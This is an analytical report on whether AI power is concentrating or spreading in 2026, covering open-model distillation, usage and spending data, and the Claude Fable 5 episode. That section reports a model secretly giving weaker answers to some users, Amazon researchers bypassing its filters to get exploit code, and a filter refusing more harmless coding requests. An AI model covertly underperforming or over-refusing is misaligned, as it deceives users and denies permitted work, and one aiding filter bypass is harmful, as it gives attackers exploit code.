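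A ban on Chinese open models, he argued, would miss both of the dangers that worry him most. One is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than the United States, and such a government could train its best model in secret and hand it only to its army. The other is misuse by criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American companies. He proposed three measures instead:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
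- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

The testing rule would bind Anthropic as much as anyone, but the other two measures would mostly affect its competitors. The strongest open models in 2026 come from Chinese labs, so if chip controls and a distillation crackdown worked as he hopes, the best free alternatives to Claude would get worse without any ban. People who share his fear of an authoritarian lead may find that acceptable, but the diffusion camp can reasonably answer that a longer lag hurts a small company in Ohio or Nairobi in much the same way a ban would.

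### What the followers copy and what they build

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, saves a developer much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. But it doesn't supply the base model, which a lab first trains on trillions of words. Most distillation happens later, when the lab refines that model in a stage called post-training.

If open models keep up mainly by copying closed ones, a short lag is evidence of dependence. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source programmers donate their time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity, and somebody has to pay for the experiments. If the claims about distillation hold, he writes, the open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Artzi has interests on both sides, because he works for Google DeepMind and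 is also a Cornell professor who says his academic research depends on open models.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training on millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that K3's poor results on cybersecurity tests fit the accusation. Presumably the reasoning is that distillation can copy only the answers a model gives, and the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking. The results could also mean that Moonshot simply hadn't trained K3 much on hacking. GLM-5.2 did even worse on these tests, so the weakness isn't unique to Moonshot.

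Artzi notes that others doubt the recent accusations because of the timeline and because they question how well the technique works. The timeline gives their doubts some support. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3 came out, and had to switch it off for part of that time, so whatever Moonshot may have copied probably came mostly from older models.

We can also estimate how much of a model's training such copying could account for. A common rule puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and about 32 billion of its parameters are active at a time. So it read roughly

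3 × 10^24 / (6 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Ten million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each (both numbers are illustrative) would come to 20 billion tokens, or about one part in 800 of the training data. Distillation on that scale can't have produced the base model, which Moonshot had to build with its own choice of data and its own engineering.

But a small amount of the right data can still improve a model a great deal. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai may have become very good at post-training, or it may have had good answers to copy, or both. DeepSeek offers a clearer example of independent work. Its 2025 paper on R1 describes an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check, without first being fine-tuned on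 worked examples.

The compute estimates are also hard to interpret. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150 half a year earlier with an estimated eleven times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Dwarkesh Patel estimates, six months of ordinary progress would cut it by less than half. Distillation might explain the rest, but so might better engineering or a mistake in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch labels speculative. By another speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used nearly ninety times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so some labs seem to get far more out of their compute than others, whether or not they use distillation.

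Amodei writes that distillation can bring China "to within a few months" of the American frontier but not level with it. The measured lags are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with Chinese labs doing all their own work with fewer chips. If an open developer took the lead on private tests across many subjects and held it, that would be evidence against his claim. K3's win in front-end coding is a small step in that direction, limited to one field and one ranking.

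Most of the evidence seems to suggest that the leading Chinese labs can build good models on their own and use American models to save time at the end of development. If American labs stopped selling their best models, the Chinese labs would keep their chips, base models and methods, but they would have to run more experiments themselves. The lag would probably grow, but nobody has measured by how much.

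### Who makes the models that people download

Most open models reach their users through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of its authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them better data than outsiders have and an interest in how important the site looks. The paper counts each user at most once a day per model. For most comparisons it excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

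Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads. Concentration then fell steeply. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists published their own versions of it. Companies' share of downloads dropped from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent.

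In 2025 concentration began to rise again. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers took 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14 percent. Another 22 percent went to three groups that repackage other people's models, mainly so that they run on smaller machines. Longpre and colleagues see a cycle in which a new technique spreads power, then the leaders of the next one concentrate it again.

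Both camps can use this evidence. Tens of thousands of people with no company behind them publish models that others download, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only concentrates. But most of them are adapting a base model that a large organization paid for. Longpre and colleagues say it is valid to credit a download either to the person who adapted the model or to the maker of the base model. Crediting the person who adapted it makes the field look much more open.

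Most downloads are also of models far from the frontier. The mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, and many were for generating images or classifying text. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 2,500 times the median. Free weights of that size are useful to companies with a rack of chips and to their customers, but not much use to a person with a laptop. Openness about how models are made has also fallen. Models with available training data made up 79 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025.

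In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models. Nvidia also sells most of the chips those models run on. It has good reason to keep the site open because it gains from having many buyers for its chips, which is also why it backs smaller cloud companies. Anyone can copy published weights to another site, so owning Hugging Face gives less control than owning a chip supply does. The purchase doesn't reduce the number of open models, but Nvidia would decide which ones the site features, what it charges for hosting, and who sees the detailed download records.

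### What a six-month lag is worth

The same lag can mean very different things, depending on how fast the leaders improve. Suppose we measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, and this length doubles at a steady rate. A leader's advantage over a follower is then

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, but AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. The table shows what a six-month lag would mean at those two rates and at three hypothetical ones, assuming the leader's model can handle a 16-hour task.

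| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times | 13.5 hours |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 9.5 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 6.6 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 hours |
| 1 month | 64 times | 15 minutes |

A six-month lag hardly matters in the top row, but in the bottom row it puts the follower so far behind that its model may as well be a different kind of product. This is why recursive self-improvement worries the centralization camp even though open models catch up within months. If AI starts to do the research, the leader's advantage can keep growing even if the lag stays at six months.

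In AISI's figures, the lag may have narrowed by about a third while the leader's advantage in task length stayed about the same or grew slightly. The middle of AISI's 2025 range is a lag of 8 months. With task length doubling every 8 months, that gives the leader a twofold advantage. The middle of its 2026 range is 5.5 months, which at a doubling time of 4.7 months gives an advantage of about 2.25 times. The ranges are wide and AISI didn't design them for this calculation, but they show why a shrinking lag on its own is weak evidence of diffusion.

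The diffusion camp can answer that many jobs require only a certain level of ability, and any model that reaches it is good enough, however far ahead the leader is. A model that can handle six-hour tasks will do a two-hour task as well as one that can handle sixteen-hour tasks, and more cheaply. The same holds for harmful uses. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, a free model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

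Reaching a capability threshold doesn't help much when people compete directly. A trading firm, an army or a lab racing to build the next model gains from being better than its rival, so an eightfold advantage matters a great deal even if the rival's model is excellent by last year's standards.

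## Records of who uses AI and who gains from it

Leading labs lose little revenue to rivals a few months behind them if buyers keep paying for the best model, but they lose a lot if buyers settle for a cheaper one. Evidence of what buyers choose comes from user counts, surveys and traffic logs, which each measure something different.

### User counts, surveys and logs

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Such a count is good evidence of how many people a product reaches, but a student who asks one question a week counts the same as an engineer who works in ChatGPT all day. OpenAI also has reason to want a large total.

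The US Census Bureau, which has no commercial stake in AI, surveys American firms about whether they use it, counting every firm equally whatever its size. The share that said yes rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. This gives a sense of how slowly firms were adopting AI while ChatGPT was passing a billion users, but it isn't a forecast, because new technologies rarely spread in a straight line.

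The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A year earlier the figure was 27 percent. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed at 37 percent over the same year. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in making those that haven't adopted it feel behind. The flat profit figure doesn't serve that interest, which makes it a little more believable.

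Logs from OpenRouter and similar routing services show which models developers use, measured by the tokens each model reads and writes. The logs include both open and closed models but cover an unusual group of customers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that OpenRouter misses use through the labs' own developer services, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines.

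### Eighty percent closed, or 66 percent Chinese and open

Longpre and colleagues mention, in their review of earlier research, that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. Akimitsu writes that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, so closed models could have had at most about 34 percent of the activity there, not 80 percent.

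The figures Longpre and colleagues cite come from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Nagle and Yue collected daily data on the models available through OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and multiplied each model's tokens by its price to estimate revenue. Open models averaged 20.67 percent of tokens and 4.18 percent of revenue. So both figures describe the same platform, roughly a year apart. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

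JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis by a French business site, found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. American models dominated until early 2026, but Chinese models took a lasting lead around March 19 and had nearly two-thirds of usage in July.

JDN therefore confirms Akimitsu's number, but not quite his description of it as the open-weight share. JDN sorted models by nationality, and the caption of Akimitsu's own chart labels the 66 percent "Chinese developers", without mentioning open weights. His text gives American developers 33 percent, which leaves only 1 percent for everyone else, so the figures must divide usage by country. Some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share in July could be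 somewhat above or below 66 percent. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), who compared open and closed models on OpenRouter directly, also reports sharp growth in open models since 2025.

Closed models can lose share on a platform while processing more tokens there. Eighty percent of 21 trillion is about 17 trillion tokens a month. If closed models had only a third of the 380 trillion, they would still process about 127 trillion, more than seven times as much.

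The revenue figure needs a separate calculation, because open models are cheaper. If open models have a share t of the tokens and cost a fraction r of the price of closed ones, then

open share of revenue = t × r / (t × r + 1 − t)

Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66 percent as much as closed ones, weighted by usage. At that price ratio, open models with 20.67 percent of tokens would take 3.9 percent of revenue, close to the 4.18 percent Nagle and Yue measured. With 66 percent of tokens, they would take 23 percent. In July 2026, closed models may therefore have had only a third of OpenRouter's tokens and still taken about three-quarters of the money. MIT Sloan's account of the study gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. That wider price gap would reduce open models' share of revenue from 23 percent to 19 percent.

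Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software, runs a second gateway much like OpenRouter and publishes monthly reports on both tokens and spending. The table's June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The price ratios for Vercel and the last spending figure come from the formula.

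| Record | Period | Open share of tokens | Open price relative to closed | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 16% | 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | 10% or less | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 17% | 9% |
| Akimitsu, OpenRouter | July 2026 | about 66%, if all Chinese models are open | 16% (assumed) | 23% |

On both platforms, open models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens averaged about half over the two months before it reached a record 62 percent on August 22. Vercel's own July figure counts only four labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the two sources may not measure quite the same thing.

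Both of the conflicting figures can therefore be true of OpenRouter at their own dates, but neither is reliable for the whole market. Longpre and colleagues repeat the 80 and 95 percent but decided against using OpenRouter for their own measurements, because they judged its users and models too limited and its numbers skewed toward models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the platform attracts people who are "more likely to be willing to use open models". The logs omit both companies that run open models on their own machines and companies that buy directly from closed labs. JDN suspects that direct buying explains why OpenAI never ranked first. Given how much revenue the closed labs report from direct customers, their share of the world's spending is probably well above three-quarters.

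Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. According to Vercel, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5 because customers gave it long agent tasks. A few heavy users can also move the totals. Constellation Research reports that in June roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model, while those models had 29 percent of all tokens. In the week to November 22, one DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's headline that month, that Chinese models led for the thirtieth week in a row, compares only the top nine models. The six Chinese models among them had 111 trillion tokens, 85 percent of the top nine's total but 53 percent of OpenRouter's.

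Vercel's data also allow an HHI weighted by spending, which could not be calculated from the counts of models and deals. In July, Anthropic collected 65 percent of spending, and that share alone contributes about 4,240 to the index, more than twice the level at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. By tokens, the squared shares of the four largest labs (Anthropic with 30 percent, DeepSeek with 25, OpenAI with 13 and Google with 11) add up to only about 1,800. The data cover one gateway, and Vercel values every request at list price, ignoring discounts, but weighting by spending instead of tokens more than doubles the index for the same customers in the same month.

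### Who keeps the gains

Records of AI use and spending don't show who is better off. A customer who pays $100 for answers worth $1,000 gains $900, while the lab gains at most $100, however high its profit margin.

Dylan Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the profits from AI have moved from one layer of the industry to another. By his account, the labs sold answers for less than the compute cost them until about the middle of 2025 and covered the loss with investors' money, while the chip companies made the profit. The labs have since moved to large positive margins. Within the chip supply chain, memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023 and now capture more than TSMC. Patel thinks companies that build applications on top of the models have captured very little, but Nagle and Yue expect them to end up with a substantial part of the gains.

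Patel's best examples of users who gain from AI are Jane Street and Meta. Meta was rumored to have made up as much as a tenth of Anthropic's business at one point. Patel says it earns far more from the models than it pays for them, by using them to improve its advertising algorithms and hold people's attention longer. These companies count as users only because they buy from AI companies. Part of a trading firm's gains comes at the expense of other traders, and it is not obvious that people who spend 5 percent longer on Instagram are better off. If most of the gains to users go to companies like these, a few large companies outside the AI industry may be receiving much of the benefit.

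If the labs keep moving compute from customers to research, as he predicts, customers may not keep the gains. He argues that a lab sells answers mainly to pay for more training, so it will shift compute to research even as sales become more profitable. He said OpenAI uses the ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 internally as well as selling it. He thought the shift had already begun at Anthropic, because its compute kept growing every month while its revenue growth had slowed since early in the year.

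Customers can get more compute even when their share of it shrinks. If a lab triples its compute and cuts the share that serves customers from 40 to 30 percent, customers get 2.25 times as much as before. They get less only if the share falls by a larger factor than the total grows. A lab could hurt them more by holding back its best model, because that model does jobs that no other can.

There is little independent evidence on the size of the gains. Nagle and Yue cite a 2025 estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that AI chatbots give consumers a surplus of $97 billion, which is the value people place on them beyond what they pay. That is more than any of Nagle and Yue's three estimates of the whole 2025 market for running language models through developer services, which range from $35 billion to $60 billion. The comparison supports Patel, and the surplus estimate covers ordinary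 people instead of trading firms. However, the surplus estimate relies on a survey, and people find it hard to put a price on something they mostly get free.

The evidence from companies is less encouraging. If business users were keeping most of the gains, one would expect more of them to report higher profits as they used AI more, but the share in McKinsey's survey stayed at 37 percent. Competition might be forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers, in which case the gains wouldn't show up as profit. Or most companies may not have gained much yet. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

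On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token rose almost 20 percent in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6 percent in July, which left it slightly above its April level. The July fall came entirely from customers moving work to cheaper models, since the average would barely have changed with June's mix of models. Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 times that of other labs in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because Claude Fable 5 came back on sale. Customers weren't getting the same models for less, but they may still have benefited, because a better model can be worth its higher price.

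Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much customers pay without an obvious reason. They looked for closed models that cost more and scored worse on benchmarks than an available open model, then simulated moving those models' users to the open alternative. On OpenRouter, this would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of the platform's revenue. Their preferred estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion, about 70 percent of all spending. When they instead simulated moving the existing users of open models to closed ones, they estimated a value of at most $1.23 billion.

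They list the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons for customers' choices, and don't accuse them of being irrational. Open models' weaker results on private tests suggest that some closed models that look inferior on public benchmarks may also be better at the customer's actual work. If so, the $24.8 billion figure would be too high. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

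### More ability or more dependence

The diffusion camp takes the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users as evidence that AI is spreading ability faster than any earlier technology did. In its view, people without money or training can get a contract explained or a program written, and they keep the benefit. The centralization camp emphasizes that these users all reach AI through one company, which chooses the model, its rules and the price. It argues that the more work people hand to the service, the harder it becomes for them to leave.

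Which camp's reading fits better depends a good deal on whether customers can switch models, and the evidence is fairly strong that developers can. Among the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens through Vercel's AI gateway in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models and three in five changed at least a quarter. In July, 81 percent of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months before. Between April and July, Google's share of the volume fell from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the first report in the series, finds no loyalty to particular labs among users of open models and says that the busiest workloads use more than 30 models on average. Vercel sells the ability to switch with one line of code, so its customers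 are probably more willing to switch than most.

Spending shifted much less. Anthropic has received more than 60 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month measured. In coding, the largest category, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. This fits a rule of thumb suggested in *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, that closed models get the high-value tasks and open models get the large volume of lower-value work. The study also found almost no relation between a model's price and its total usage, so low prices alone don't win customers.

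The centralization camp can argue from this that customers switch freely when little is at stake but not for expensive work. Vercel itself attributes Anthropic's premium to work that the cheap models can't yet do. If so, the premium will last only as long as Anthropic's lead. The first sign of pressure on it came in July, when the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in a month. Almost all of that growth came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which customers bought even though they cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The four largest frontier labs' combined share of spending fell to 89 percent, after at least seven months at 93 percent or more, but Google accounted for most of that fall and Anthropic's share held.

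One of Vercel's examples gives only limited evidence of switching, because few teams had had time to try the model before it was suspended. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and it returned on July 1 after a three-week suspension, which must have begun within days of the release. Its daily volume went back to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that the work came back with different customers.

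The gateways also have no data on people who use a chat app. Someone with two years of saved conversations in ChatGPT may find it harder to leave than a programmer who can switch models by changing one line of code. Good alternatives matter to the ChatGPT user mainly if ChatGPT gets much worse or much more expensive.

Switching to an open model also makes a customer less dependent on any one company to run it. In 2025, a buyer could get GPT-5 from OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, according to Nagle and Yue. If one of the 16 raised its price or shut down, the buyer could get the same model from another. The buyer would still rely on DeepSeek for the next version, and on a provider having enough chips to run the model.

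## Cases of governments and companies exercising power through AI

Developers can switch models easily as long as the models stay on sale, but in June 2026 one of the most capable models in the world went off sale within hours of a government letter. A case like this can show that someone holds a power and has used it, but not how often this happens, because journalists report the dramatic episodes and nobody records the occasions when a company or agency could have intervened and didn't.

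### How Claude Fable 5 disappeared and came back

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters against misuse in hacking and biology. When a filter caught a request, the user saw a notice and a weaker model answered instead.

Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety tests, described an exception for users who asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the software that trains large models. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well, and they would see no sign of it. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. It expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than one organization in a thousand.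 Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributes the policy to a fear of speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It adds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Concern about safety or about competitors could have led to this policy, so the policy alone doesn't show which mattered more.

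Within about a day, by the afternoon of June 10, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It told developers that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because users can probe it, and that it had wanted to release the model quickly. On June 11 it revised the system card. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, but Fable 5 now passes such requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user so. Willison welcomed the change but said it would have been much better to drop this category of refusal altogether.

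The government's letter arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

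Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same code from a Chinese model, and the order withheld very little from him. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, at a time when it wanted its product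 back on sale.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on July 1 Fable 5 was back on sale, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of its compute for government research.

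### An order without a published rule

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it now needs an export license. Lawyers doubted that the department could use it this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, whereas his order covered every foreigner in the world.

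Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument the government might make, which is that giving users access to a model may amount to handing over the technology, because they can distill the model by asking it enough questions. But the same rules exempt the compiled form of ordinary software from this kind of control when a foreigner receives it in the United States, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of extraction should count for AI models and not for other programs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

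In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that the letter had gone out without an interagency review, which he said it didn't need. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the president's June 2 executive order as the framework for future releases. That order lets developers give the government their models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, but Kessler added that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it.

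On June 26, the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A letter to one company may therefore have changed how another released its model, though OpenAI might have agreed to the restriction anyway. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, adds that a classified threshold determines which models the executive order covers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government is treating companies alike.

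### An off switch, or a reason to leave

People in the centralization camp can take two lessons from June, one of them about Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. If better models speed up AI research, such a policy would by itself widen the leader's advantage. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows science down. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to make it.

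The other lesson, about state power, is the stronger of the two. Anthropic's policy affected a small share of its traffic, and public anger forced the company to partly reverse it within a day. The Commerce Department cut off access to a product for every customer in the world, and only the department could restore it.

In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argues that both acts are pushing businesses and governments to find AI that nobody else can switch off. China's chip industry moved slowly for decades, he writes, until the United States restricted its supply, and America began looking seriously for other sources of rare-earth minerals when China threatened to cut it off. On this account, suppliers that cut off access lose power because their customers look for alternatives. Ng concedes that training frontier models is hard and that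 the alternatives may not succeed. He also has a stake in the matter because he sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report behind the order, as his newsletter discloses in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The evidence that customers looked elsewhere is thin. Open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose in July, but this may have been due more to Kimi K3's release than to the suspension, and Fable 5's volume there recovered once the model was available again. A careful company would probably keep using the best model and arrange a backup, which would barely change either figure.

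The record is clearer for governments, and Britain's is the best documented. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy*, published on July 7, 2026, cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The Next Web reported that the British government had asked the US government for an exemption without success, though the British government reportedly denied asking. Kahn, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that by August the British government was studying how much losing access to frontier models would hurt the country, partly because of the Fable case.

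Britain's spending is weaker evidence for Ng than it looks, because the government had decided on it before the events of June strengthened the case for it. Kahn mentions a £1.1 billion hardware plan and a £500 million sovereign AI fund as the government's answer to this vulnerability. But the government announced the hardware plan on June 8, four days before the letter, and the fund is older still. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), which the Sovereign AI Fund published that same month, reports three months of applications.

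The sums are also small compared with what the labs have. Applicants to the fund asked for 67 million GPU hours. About 7,600 chips could supply that in a year, which is well under 1 percent of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. According to the University of Oxford, Britain hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, which should worry the diffusion camp more. A British hospital that moved from Claude to a free Chinese model would not be affected by a letter to Anthropic, but it might be running that model on servers that an American company could also shut off.

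### Who can stop a laboratory

A working check, as defined here, lets someone outside a company change what the company does, against its wishes, under a rule it could have known in advance. The backlash of June 10 did change the company's behavior, although researchers had wanted the restriction removed and it was only made visible. The Commerce letter changed the company's behavior dramatically, but not under a rule it could have known in advance. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set down in law.

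On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that does not compel the companies to do anything. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could still matter a good deal if companies publish the findings, since embarrassment worked in June. But a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord, and nobody could sue it for leaving.

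State laws do have legal force. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. At its August pace, Anthropic's revenue reaches that amount about every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. Both laws mainly require disclosure. They may make the labs more careful, and they give outsiders facts to use in their arguments, but the same people still decide what to build and who may use it.

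The most forceful local check has come from opponents of data centers, most of whom aren't trying to regulate AI models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. The count combines blocked projects with those delayed by a few months, so nobody can tell from it how much capacity the opponents prevented.

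Local residents can block a data center, which most legislators have not managed to do. Doing so probably doesn't disperse power, because scarcer compute favors the labs that can pay the most for it. A county that rejects a data center may slow AI down while helping the leading labs stay ahead.

The companies are also spending money to influence lawmakers. The political fund Leading the Future began with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million from the investor Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Employees of the big AI companies have organized a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations. Politicians as far apart as Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren complain about concentrated corporate power in similar terms, which suggests a national law is possible, but Congress hasn't passed one.

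### The Pentagon and the terms of use

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply the Pentagon, and in talks over renewing it, the military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). The Pentagon answered that the exceptions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered those uses.

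At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The label was more dangerous, because the Pentagon wanted it to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, including those that mainly serve civilians.

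Court rulings have been mixed. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the label while it reviewed a separate challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Lin then ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

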